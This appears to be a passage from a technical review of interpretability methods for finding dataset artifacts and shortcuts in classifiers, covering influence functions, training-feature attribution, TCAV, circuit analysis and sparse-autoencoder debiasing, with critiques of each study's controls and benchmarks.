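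Even for negation, the planted-word results are probably optimistic. An invented token has no other use in the language, so a model can learn to treat it only as a label. The planted string "tq" in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) similarly stands out from the ordinary words around it in a film review. But the model needs the meaning of "nobody" for the task itself, so a high attribution score for the word can't show whether the model is using that meaning or the annotators' habit.

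## Do influential training examples reveal the artifact?

Annotators' habits leave artifacts in the training data, so a researcher can also look for them there by using training-data attribution to rank examples by their influence on a prediction. If a model answers "entailment" because the hypothesis repeats the premise's words, the top-ranked examples should include other pairs with the same kind of overlap. A reader who sees several of these pairs together might notice the overlap, which a map that highlights every word of the input can't show.

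### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the predictions. Doing this for every example in a large dataset would take too much compute. Influence functions instead estimate the result from a single trained model, by calculating how the prediction would change if one example had slightly more weight in training.

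The calculation uses the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from a given label. Let g_train be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the model's weights, and g_test the same gradient for the test input. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Counting the training example more, by a small amount ε, moves the weights by about −ε H⁻¹ g_train, which changes the test loss by −ε times the following score:

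influence = g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) computes the test loss for the answer the model gave, right or wrong. A positive score then means that the training example supports that answer, and that removing the example should make the model less confident in the answer.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. H is also enormous because it has one row for every weight. Han and colleagues fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's twelve layers, on 10,000 examples, and scoring those examples for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

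Methods that need less computation leave out H. One takes the plain product g_test · g_train. Another, gradient cosine similarity, also divides by the lengths of both gradients. A third ignores gradients and compares the network's activations for the two inputs. These choices can change the ranking. Suppose g_test is (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (3, 4). The plain product gives them scores of 1 and 3, while the cosine gives them 1 and 0.6. The plain product ranks the second example higher only because its gradient is long, as gradients often are for mislabelled or unusual examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports that influence functions have the same weakness and often return outliers. Relative influence functions correct for it by dividing the score by the length of H⁻¹ g_train.

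Artifacts are spread over many examples, which poses a further problem for all these scores. Deleting one of the many MNLI pairs in which word overlap indicates entailment would hardly change a model's reliance on overlap. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists known objections to leave-one-out estimates, including that they miss group effects and are sensitive to randomness in retraining.

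### Word overlap among the influential examples

Han and colleagues therefore checked their scores on groups of training examples. For each test input, they deleted a tenth of the training examples and retrained BERT, using five random seeds. Deleting the most supportive tenth lowered the model's confidence in its NLI answers by 11.6% on average, while deleting a random tenth raised it by 0.1%. For sentiment, confidence fell by 6.0% and 1.7%, respectively. So the top-ranked examples do affect the model's confidence as a group.

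They then computed influence for 30 pairs from HANS, a test set for overlap heuristics. For one pair, BERT correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The inference depends on the passive verb, but the training pair that most supported the prediction had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another supportive pair had "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price".

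To measure this pattern, they related each training pair's word overlap to its influence I, in standard deviations from the mean. Pairs that strongly oppose an answer should also share their words if overlap matters, so they fitted a curve that can rise at both ends:

overlap ≈ a·I² + b·I + c

The average a was about 0.0033 for the HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, then for the HANS pairs, training pairs ten standard deviations from the mean (averaging those above and below it) share about 33 percentage points more of their words than training pairs at the mean. For the MNLI pairs, the difference is 6.5 points.

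Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap for natural examples. They may be right, but the difference could also come from how HANS was built. Every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so it may resemble high-overlap training pairs in the model's gradients whether or not overlap decides the answer. Consistent with this, the coefficient was almost identical for the HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment (0.00328) and those it labelled as non-entailment (0.00330). Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still detects the overlap when it answers "non-entailment". But a model can detect overlap without relying on it, and they had no control model to test which was happening.

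A second experiment comes closer to revealing the artifact. The researchers negated the hypotheses of the entailed HANS pairs, so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. This fits a model that weighs two competing artifacts, but the edit also reduced the overlap. In this example, the premise contains all five words of the original hypothesis but only four of the seven in the negated one.

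### Do the rankings return the right examples?

Han and colleagues say that an artifact must appear in the most influential examples before we can conclude that the model exploited it, but that its appearance there is not enough. Sindlinger and colleagues' results cast some doubt on whether it must appear there. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style language models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen property, such as a reflexive pronoun. If only the model trained on the full corpus prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it presumably learned the difference from the sentences the other model never saw, and an influence ranking should place those sentences near the top.

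One study ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one. In the largest models, up to 86% of the top ten had the property being tested when it was a quantifier after "there", as in "There are few cars", compared with at most 30% for reflexives and 35% for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Similarly, an artifact could be missing from much of a ranking even though the model uses it. However, these tests covered grammar and facts, and a cue in thousands of labelled examples may be easier to find.

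Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the trained model. It returned a sentence with a reflexive every time, matched the best influence method on one other grammatical property, and did worse on the rest. Keyword search is therefore a useful baseline for text, as edge detection is for images. If it finds the artifact as well as the influence method does, the influence ranking may only reflect resemblance between texts.

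Their subtraction would also suit tests with artifacts. Subtracting each training example's influence on a counterfactual edit that lacks the cue should remove much of the effect that the rest of the input has on the ranking.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

Even with a perfect ranking, the reader must still work out what the top-ranked film reviews have in common. Pezeshkpour and colleagues address this with training-feature attribution, which scores the words inside the influential training examples. They present the results in three ways: by highlighting words in single examples, by counting the highest-scoring words across many examples, and by training a simple classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential and listing the words with the largest coefficients.

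*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applies the idea to pixels. It computes the gradient cosine similarity between a training image and a test image, then takes the gradient of that similarity with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting map highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the training image's support for the prediction.

Influential training examples can expose a cue that is absent from the test input. In one experiment, the training pictures of sheep had a red square on them, but those of cows did not. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. On one of these test pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since there was no square to highlight. The most influential training images were sheep with squares, and their maps highlighted the square.

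In the same paper's experiment with squares on pictures of dogs, a larger share of the highest-scoring pixels fell on the square as the networks relied on it more. But the number of training images with a square also rose. A map that highlights any bright square would show a similar trend. A better control would be a network trained with squares on every class equally often.

### Ratings and word overlap

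Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their method on two documented artifacts. For the first, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 IMDB reviews and explained its predictions for 100 others that all contained the reviewer's rating out of ten. A method succeeded on a review if its top five words included a number from 1 to 10. For the second, they trained a model on 10,000 MNLI pairs and looked at HANS pairs that it wrongly labelled as entailment. A method succeeded if the top word in the training example appeared in both the premise and hypothesis of that example.

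| Method | IMDB: rating found (%) | HANS: shared word found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 20.0 | – |
| Competency (another word-label statistic) | 0.0 | – |
| Gradient | 64.0 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78.0 | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| Similarity + gradient | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| Similarity + classifier | 99.0 | – |
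| Relative influence + gradient | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + classifier | 48.0 | – |

The last six rows are versions of training-feature attribution. "Similarity" ranks training examples by the distance between their representations and the test input's. The two word statistics each produce one list for the whole dataset, so they are not comparable with the rest. The 20% means one of the five words on that list was a number.

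Training-feature attribution can find both artifacts, but the results depend heavily on which example-scoring and feature-scoring methods are combined. Relative influence with the gradient found the rating in 98% of reviews, but on HANS it barely improved on relative influence alone. Similarity with integrated gradients did best on HANS but found fewer ratings in the reviews than integrated gradients alone.

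The HANS scores also need a stricter baseline than 16.7%. If a ranking returns pairs that share 80% of their words, a randomly picked word from them will count as a success about 80% of the time. The high scores for similarity may therefore come mostly from the choice of pairs rather than the highlighting. Since HANS inputs have complete overlap, a similarity ranking might also return high-overlap pairs for a model that doesn't rely on overlap.

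For IMDB, the researchers did check whether the model relies on the rating. Deleting the rating changed the predicted label for 9% of the test reviews. Replacing it with ten minus the rating changed 34%, and replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. So the model uses ratings, but in 62 of the 100 reviews even the most contradictory rating did not change the prediction. A tool that leaves the rating out of the top five words for some of those reviews may be right, but the test counts this as a failure.

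The correct detection rate is probably somewhere between 38% and 100%. The model's confidence in its original answers also fell, so it may give the rating some weight even in reviews where the other words determine the answer. Without knowing the correct rate, we can't say that a score of 99% is better than 78%. The *quanda* toolkit for evaluating training-data attribution (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem. Its shortcut test adds a yellow box to some training images of one class, and lets users drop test images on which the network probably did not use the box. The same filter would reduce the IMDB test to the reviews where changing the rating changes the answer.

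Both tests also start from inputs chosen because they contain the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach. Anyone who can build a set like HANS already suspects word overlap. With an ordinary sample of reviews, a person would have to notice the ratings from far fewer examples.

### Artifacts nobody had reported

Eshuijs and colleagues observe that studies of shortcut detection in text tend to reuse documented cases. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked for new ones. They trained a model to classify tweets as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic, using 5,000 tweets from a labelled dataset, and examined the tweets it misclassified. Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obvious. After they excluded words found in a hate-speech lexicon, training-feature attribution returned "@", "white", "trash", "!",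 "you" and "is", while ordinary feature attribution returned a full stop, "you", "@", "the", a colon and "&".

To check these tokens, the researchers masked each one and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking a random token changed 1.8% of predictions, while masking "white" changed 33.3%, "you" 13.6%, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "trash" 5.0%. The model evidently relies on these tokens, but some of them may not be artifacts. "White trash" is an insult, and "@" and "you" often indicate that a tweet addresses somebody, which may well be more common among abusive tweets in any sample. The punctuation marks are more convincing as artifacts.

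The second discovery came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. For the question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example asked whether Thai basil is the same as sweet basil. The researchers suspected that the model depended on the question's form, so they rewrote every "Is X the same as Y?" question in the test set in two ways. Changing the question to "Is X and Y the same?" should not affect the answer, but 10% of predictions changed. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of predictions changed.

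The results clearly show that the model mishandles "different", but they are weaker evidence that it relies on the original wording. A model that depended on the exact form should have changed more than 10% of its answers when the form changed. A model that mostly ignored the question and answered from the passage would produce similar results. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also acknowledge that the form does not correlate with either answer, so it doesn't meet their own definition of an artifact.

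The final experiment tested whether people could use the explanations. Nine graduate students tried to identify artifacts planted in IMDB reviews, such as six neutral adjectives that appeared before nouns in positive training reviews, by examining ten misclassified reviews. They could also type in their own text and see the model's prediction. Each student did three tasks, with a different tool and type of artifact each time.

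| Tool | Artifacts identified (%) | Queries to the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative influence | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Relative influence + gradient | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Students who saw only the influential reviews mostly gave up early. Those who used training-feature attribution did best, though they also made the most queries, so some of their success may have come from testing the model directly. With nine sessions per tool, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain. The students also knew that the artifacts were specific words, which favours tools that highlight words.

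## Can the artifact be found in a model's internal concepts, features and circuits?

Highlighting words helps reveal cues that are themselves words, like the adjectives those students were looking for. It helps less with cues such as word overlap, the length of a person's hair or the look of images from a particular hospital's scanner. A network's answers can depend on such a cue only if its activations contain some information about it, so several tools search the activations for either a direction that represents the cue or the components that carry it to the output.

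### Testing a named concept

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) starts from a concept that the researcher names. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method. To test whether a Waterbirds classifier uses water, a researcher would:

1. Collect some pictures of water and some random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
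3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v perpendicular to that surface points towards "water".
4. For each picture of a waterbird, compute S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the "waterbird" output with respect to the activations.
5. Report the share of waterbird pictures for which S is positive.

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one gull is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving the activations slightly towards "water" raises the output for "waterbird". If S is positive for 90 of 100 waterbirds, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of S, so it measures how often moving towards the concept raises the output, but not by how much. It would still be 0.9 if every effect were a thousand times smaller.

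Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test discarded a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in pictures of zebras.

The test can't show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked first, presumably because of the executives' suits. A vector built from pictures of water might likewise represent blueness or a flat horizon.

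To check TCAV against a known answer, the researchers planted captions in photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In the cleanest dataset, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. In others, random words replaced some of the captions. They trained four networks on datasets with different proportions of random captions, then measured the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. A network that had learned to read the captions instead of recognising the objects should do badly on these.

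At every noise level, the networks recognised cabs well without captions, and TCAV gave the cab pictures a higher score than the captions. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the TCAV score for the pictures. The trends in accuracy and TCAV score match, but four networks are too few for a precise measurement.

The ground truth is also incomplete. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can recognise a cab from the picture alone, but not that it ignores the caption when there is one. A picture of a cab labelled "cucumber" would test that more directly.

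TCAV can confirm a suspicion about captions, but somebody has to have the suspicion first and collect the examples.

### Finding concepts through a model's mistakes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) try to find artifacts without suspecting a particular one in advance. Their method needs a trained classifier and a held-out set of images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for backgrounds or any other cue.

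They first build a list of concepts for each class. They take the images that the network assigns to the class, crop them into patches and record the activations for each patch in a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates A as the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. Both matrices are non-negative, so the method has to describe every patch as a sum of concepts, such as some sea plus some feathers. For Waterbirds, the researchers used ten concepts per class and patches 50 pixels wide.

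They then look at the network's mistakes. For each misclassified image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations a, and take one step in the direction that would correct the answer:

a′ = a − d · ∇L(a)

The weights stay fixed, and d is the size of the step. Comparing the concepts in a and a′ shows what the network would need to add or remove to classify the image correctly. Each concept's score is the average of two numbers. The first is the increase in the share of false negatives (missed members of the class) where the concept is present. The second is the decrease in that share among false positives (images wrongly assigned to the class).

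Suppose the network labels 100 waterbirds as landbirds. A sea concept is present in 10 of them before the step and 80 after it, an increase of 0.7. The network also labels 50 landbirds as waterbirds, and the sea concept is present in 45 of them before the step and 15 after it, a decrease of 0.6. The concept's score is the average of the two changes, 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag anything above 0.55 as a likely artifact.

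The reasoning is that an image of a missed waterbird still contains the bird, so the evidence it lacks probably comes from the scenery. This is plausible when scenery causes most of the errors. But if the network misses a gull because the gull is tiny or half hidden, the correction should add bird features, and the method may flag a legitimate concept.

On Waterbirds, the method recovers the artifact. An automatic image labeller described the most common flagged concept for landbirds with terms such as "bamboo" and "phyllostachys", a genus of bamboo. These terms match bamboo forest, one of the two land scenes that the dataset's creators used. The labels for waterbirds included "wave" and "sea".

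Concepts that scored above 0.55 had, on average, more than 80% background pixels in their most typical patches, but that may be close to chance, depending on how much of each picture the birds fill. More convincingly, flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.389 with the labeled background type, compared with 0.154 for the others, counting only statistically significant correlations.

Vitry and colleagues also tested what happens when they subtract the flagged concepts from the activations of new images, without retraining. They ran the same experiment on two other datasets. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose colour matches the digit 95% of the time in training. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Most blond people in its training set are women. For Colored MNIST, the researchers searched for concepts in three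 held-out sets with different relationships between colour and digit.

| Dataset | Correlation with known cue: flagged concepts | Other concepts | Worst-group accuracy (%) | After removing flagged concepts | After removing random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, colours as in training | 0.418 | 0.261 | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| Colored MNIST, colours unrelated to digits | 0.399 | 0.156 | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
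| Colored MNIST, colours reassigned | 0.479 | 0.140 | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Waterbirds | 0.389 | 0.154 | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA | 0.163 | 0.124 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 17.9 percentage points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. These are useful gains for a method that needs no group labels or retraining, but methods that use both reach worst-group accuracies of 87 to 93% on Waterbirds (with a larger network) and 81 to 89% on CelebA.

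The table also shows that a tool can recover an artifact without correcting for it. On Colored MNIST, the flagged concepts match the cue at least as well as on Waterbirds, but removing them lowers worst-group accuracy. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network's representations of colour and shape overlap, so removing one damages the other. On CelebA, the match is weakest, but removing the flagged concepts still improves worst-group accuracy. Such an improvement is therefore poor evidence that a tool has identified the documented artifact.

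The Colored MNIST experiments include control models trained on digits with random colours. At the 0.55 threshold Vitry and colleagues use, the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts in these models, depending on the held-out set, though none scored above 0.7. These were false alarms, contrary to their claim that the method does not invent artifacts for these models. The flagged concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them cut worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. Someone without group labels could not easily tell them from real artifacts, and would make the network worse by removing them.

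### Does the CelebA result count as recovery?

On CelebA, no flagged concept correlated above 0.4 with the gender label. The typical patches for the flagged concepts showed hair, lips, eye make-up, foreheads and dark backgrounds. If gender is the correct answer, the method mostly missed it.

Vitry and colleagues partly blame their tool, which builds its list of concepts from small patches of the image. Information about gender is spread over the whole face, so the list may have no single entry for it. Cropping works well on Waterbirds because the bird and the scenery occupy different parts of the image. Cropping can't separate hair colour from hair length, because every patch of hair contains both.

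However, the gender label may be the wrong ground truth. The network was trained without it, on photographs in which blond hair went together with long hair, make-up and other features that distinguish the women in CelebA from the men. If the network learned to rely on long hair, it might do well on blond men with long hair and badly on blond women with short hair. A tool that reported "long hair" would then be more accurate than one that reported "gender", but would score worse against the gender labels.

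Some evidence suggests that the tool may be at fault. Achara and colleagues corrected a similar face classifier by dampening gender regions and amplifying hair, which greatly improved its worst-group accuracy. That network evidently relied heavily on cues outside the hair, and a method that compared whole faces could locate them. However, Vitry and colleagues studied different networks, which may have learned different cues.

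The method may instead have produced the 10.4-point gain by removing part of the task. One concept flagged for the "not blond" class shows only dark hair, which is valid evidence that somebody isn't blond. Removing it should make the network predict "blond" more often. If blond men are the group the network classifies least accurately, this could produce the gain without reducing the network's reliance on gender cues. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 81.3% to 86.4% and overall accuracy fell slightly, which is consistent with such a shift. The random removals don't rule out this explanation either, because their results varied widely (45.4 ± 17.9%).

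A researcher could use counterfactual edits to distinguish between these explanations. They could lengthen a man's hair in a photograph without changing his face, or change the face and keep the hair, and record the network's output before and after removing the flagged concepts. Without such a check, we can't fairly count the mismatch with the gender label as a failure of the tool, or the gain in accuracy as a success at finding the artifact.

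### Tracing an actor's name through GPT-2

Circuit analysis aims to identify which components carry the cue to the output. Eshuijs and colleagues applied it to their GPT-2 classifiers, which were trained on reviews that paired one actor's name with positive labels and another's with negative ones.

They first varied how often the names appeared in the training reviews. When the names were in 1% of the reviews, the model relied on them almost completely, and adding the "positive" actor's name to negative reviews reduced accuracy to between 1% and 7%. At 0.3%, the same change lowered accuracy by 24 to 51 percentage points, depending on the pair of actors.

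At 0.1%, the effect was still substantial on average, but it varied widely between models. The "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the four pairs of actors and by less than one point for the other two, even though the training data had the same artifact at the same strength in all four cases. A researcher who skipped the reliance check would have expected a tool to find a shortcut that two of the models hardly used, at least in negative reviews.

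The cue also doesn't have to match the label every time. With names in 0.1% of reviews, a name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when 80% of that actor's reviews had the expected label and the rest had the opposite one.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components involved. They ran the model on a positive review containing the "negative" actor, then on a copy with a random name of the same gender and token length. They saved the activations from the copy and reran the original review with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the component carries information about the actor, the replacement should move the output towards "positive". Path patching also lets the researcher choose which later components receive the replaced activations, which separates a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other components.

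GPT-2's two main kinds of component are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. In an analysis of 200 reviews, head 11.2, an attention head in the last layer, had the largest direct effect, with smaller contributions from heads 10.10 and 10.6. No MLP had a significant direct effect. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names.

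The researchers then patched components only through these heads and found that the MLPs mattered, especially the one in the first layer. They conclude that this early MLP adds information associated with the actor at the position of the name, and the late heads copy it to the position where the model gives its answer. Head 11.2 was also among the three most important heads for the other three pairs of actors, though the other heads in the top three varied.

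A plausible circuit may account for only part of the behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues tested one by giving the model reviews with random names and replacing only the circuit's activations with those from reviews that named the "negative" actor. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with random names, 63.5% with the real "negative" actor and 72.1% with the circuit's activations replaced. They calculated that the circuit reproduced 57% of the drop. On negative reviews, where the actor's name makes the right answer easier, it reproduced 69% of the gain. A substantial part of the effect must therefore come from outside the circuit.

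Switching off the heads that strongly favoured one label had a larger effect. The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that these heads matter for the shortcut but little for the rest of the task.

The results also gave Eshuijs and colleagues an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It selects the heads that push the output strongly towards either label, then scores each token i by summing over those heads:

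score(i) = Σ (attention to token i) × (label information the head would copy from token i)

The label information is the difference between what the copied vector would add to the "positive" output and what it would add to the "negative" output. A token scores highly if a head attends to it and the vector copied from it would favor one label over the other.

HTA did at least as well as LIME at telling the planted actor from random names. It did better on Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of name divided by their typical spread. A large d makes it easier to choose a threshold for flagging a name. HTA also takes much less compute, since it needs one run of the model while LIME needs a thousand or more.

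HTA has some success beyond planted names. In a review that ended "Rating: 4/10", it gave "10" by far the highest score, while LIME's top word was "vampire" and integrated gradients' was "annoy". But the main comparison favours HTA, because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes the same shortcut. They also warn that HTA could mislead when a model does use context, because information about a whole sentence may accumulate at its final full stop, which HTA would then highlight.

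Circuit analysis was easiest in the models whose shortcut anyone could have detected without it, by swapping the names. When the names were common in the training data, a few components accounted for most of the shortcut's effect. When they were rare, the effect was spread over more components, and the most important head no longer distinguished the planted name from a random one.

### A head that attends to marks on X-rays

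Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a similar component in an image model. They examined all 144 attention heads of ViT-Base/16 on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, and one head, L8H10, stood out. The model divides each image into 196 patches. On an X-ray with text in the top left corner, L8H10 placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there, 68 times the share that uniform attention would give.

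In 123 of the 200 images (62%), the head's attention to that corner was more than twice its attention to the central area, where the lungs are. To test whether the text caused this, Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted over the corner with texture copied from its surroundings. This raised the head's attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 on average in the 123 images and left it unchanged in the other 77. The researchers also found the same behaviour in 79% of images from an NIH collection, and similar heads in two other networks.

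This is good evidence that the head responds to text in the corner, but not that the network relies on a dataset artifact. The network had learned from ordinary photographs, not X-rays, so it couldn't have learned that hospital markings predict disease. A head that responds to small areas of high contrast would behave the same way.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched off L8H10 in a classifier that someone else had fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head attended to the corner and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Switching off two more heads changed the diagnosis for 9.8% and 11.7% of these groups, respectively (p = 0.532). Switching off L8H10 alone gave a similar result in a second classifier.

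The researchers conclude that the network stores the information redundantly, so removing a few heads leaves the shortcut intact and tests of the output can't detect it. That is possible, since many parts of the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study also revealed the hospital. But the results fit the simpler explanation that these classifiers don't use the text. The two additional heads are weak candidates for storing a backup copy of the information, because they concentrated their attention on any one patch hardly more than many unfocused heads did.

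Painting over the text and recording the diagnosis, rather than the head's attention, would settle much of this. Painting over the text removes it for every component, so redundancy inside the network can't mask the effect. If the diagnosis didn't change, L8H10 would detect a potential artifact without contributing to the answer, and reporting it as a shortcut would be a false alarm.

### Removing gender from a classifier

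A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers finer units than attention heads. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ Σ fᵢvᵢ + b

where each vᵢ is a feature from a large dictionary, fᵢ is the strength of that feature, b is a constant, and most of the fᵢ are zero for any given input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to find and remove an artifact with a procedure they call SHIFT.

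They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. From it they made a training set with only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. SHIFT then has four steps:

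1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's loss, by approximating the result of setting that feature to zero. Keep the features with large effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each remaining feature most strongly, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

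The first step left 67 features, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. In the table below, the "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
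| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender without using any example in which gender and profession disagreed. Removing the features that people chose by reading worked at least as well as removing those a program chose using the gender labels. Removing individual neurons worked much worse, and Marks and colleagues could hardly interpret the neurons.

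They present SHIFT as a way to remove a cue without knowing it in advance. The procedure allows this, because in step 2 people judge only whether a feature is relevant to the job. But the people who judged the features had built the biased dataset and knew that gender was the problem. A better test would use judges who knew only that the task was to tell professors from nurses.

### Did SHIFT need a sparse autoencoder?

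The undated post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the dataset is too easy a test to show what SAEs add. Biographies reveal gender mainly through words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", so an SAE that only recognised individual words could do well.

Ten of the 55 features come from the SAE applied to the word embeddings, before the language model has processed any context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. The later features have some effect, but most of the improvement for the worst group comes from removing the features that detect particular words.

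The post also tests a baseline with no SAE, a new classifier trained on the biased biographies with gendered pronouns and titles deleted. It reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% for the worst group, the same as SHIFT with retraining. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, which used activations from an earlier layer of Pythia. At the layer Marks and colleagues used, the baseline reached only 86.5%.

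Deleting words requires knowing which words to delete, but a list of SAE features might reveal a cue that nobody had considered. The experiment can't measure this advantage, which is potentially SHIFT's main one, because the cue was already known. SHIFT may also have worked here only because removing the features amounted to deleting the words. If so, it may fail on abstract artifacts such as word overlap, where deleting words fails too. The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it cites later studies with promising results on harder datasets.

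### What the SHIFT score measures

Researchers have since turned the procedure into a benchmark for comparing SAEs. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that removing features recovers:

score = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced test data, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are removed, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90, removing them recovers 0.15 of a possible 0.25, and the score is 0.6. With the accuracies Marks and colleagues report, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

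The benchmark replaces the human reader with a program. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes how the program trains a classifier to predict gender from the activations, ranks the SAE's features by their contribution to that prediction and sets the top 20 to zero. This takes less effort than human judgement and is more consistent, but it requires gender labels. A high score therefore shows that an SAE has features through which a known cue can be removed, but not that someone looking through the features would have discovered the cue.

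The score also doesn't show which groups benefit. In the table above, the features that people chose and those chosen with gender labels both gave 88.5% accuracy, so their scores would be identical. But worst-group accuracy was 76.0% for one set and 62.9% for the other.

Scores on the automated version can be very low. Gadgil and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M and tested them on four pairs of professions. Their best method, which trains eight SAEs in sequence so that each one represents what the previous ones missed, scored between 0.013 and 0.066. For professors and nurses, the method recovered less than 7% of the lost accuracy.

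This result may be compatible with the much better one from Marks and colleagues, who removed 55 features from many parts of the model, including the embeddings. The benchmark removed only 20, all from a single layer. If dozens of features carry information about gender, removing 20 may leave the classifier with plenty to use. Gadgil and colleagues' other method, which combines eight SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, scored lower than a single large SAE on all four pairs. The researchers suggest that the combined dictionary contained too many near-copies of the same gender features for 20 removals to cover. A low score may therefore reflect duplicated features rather than missing ones.

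### One cue, many features

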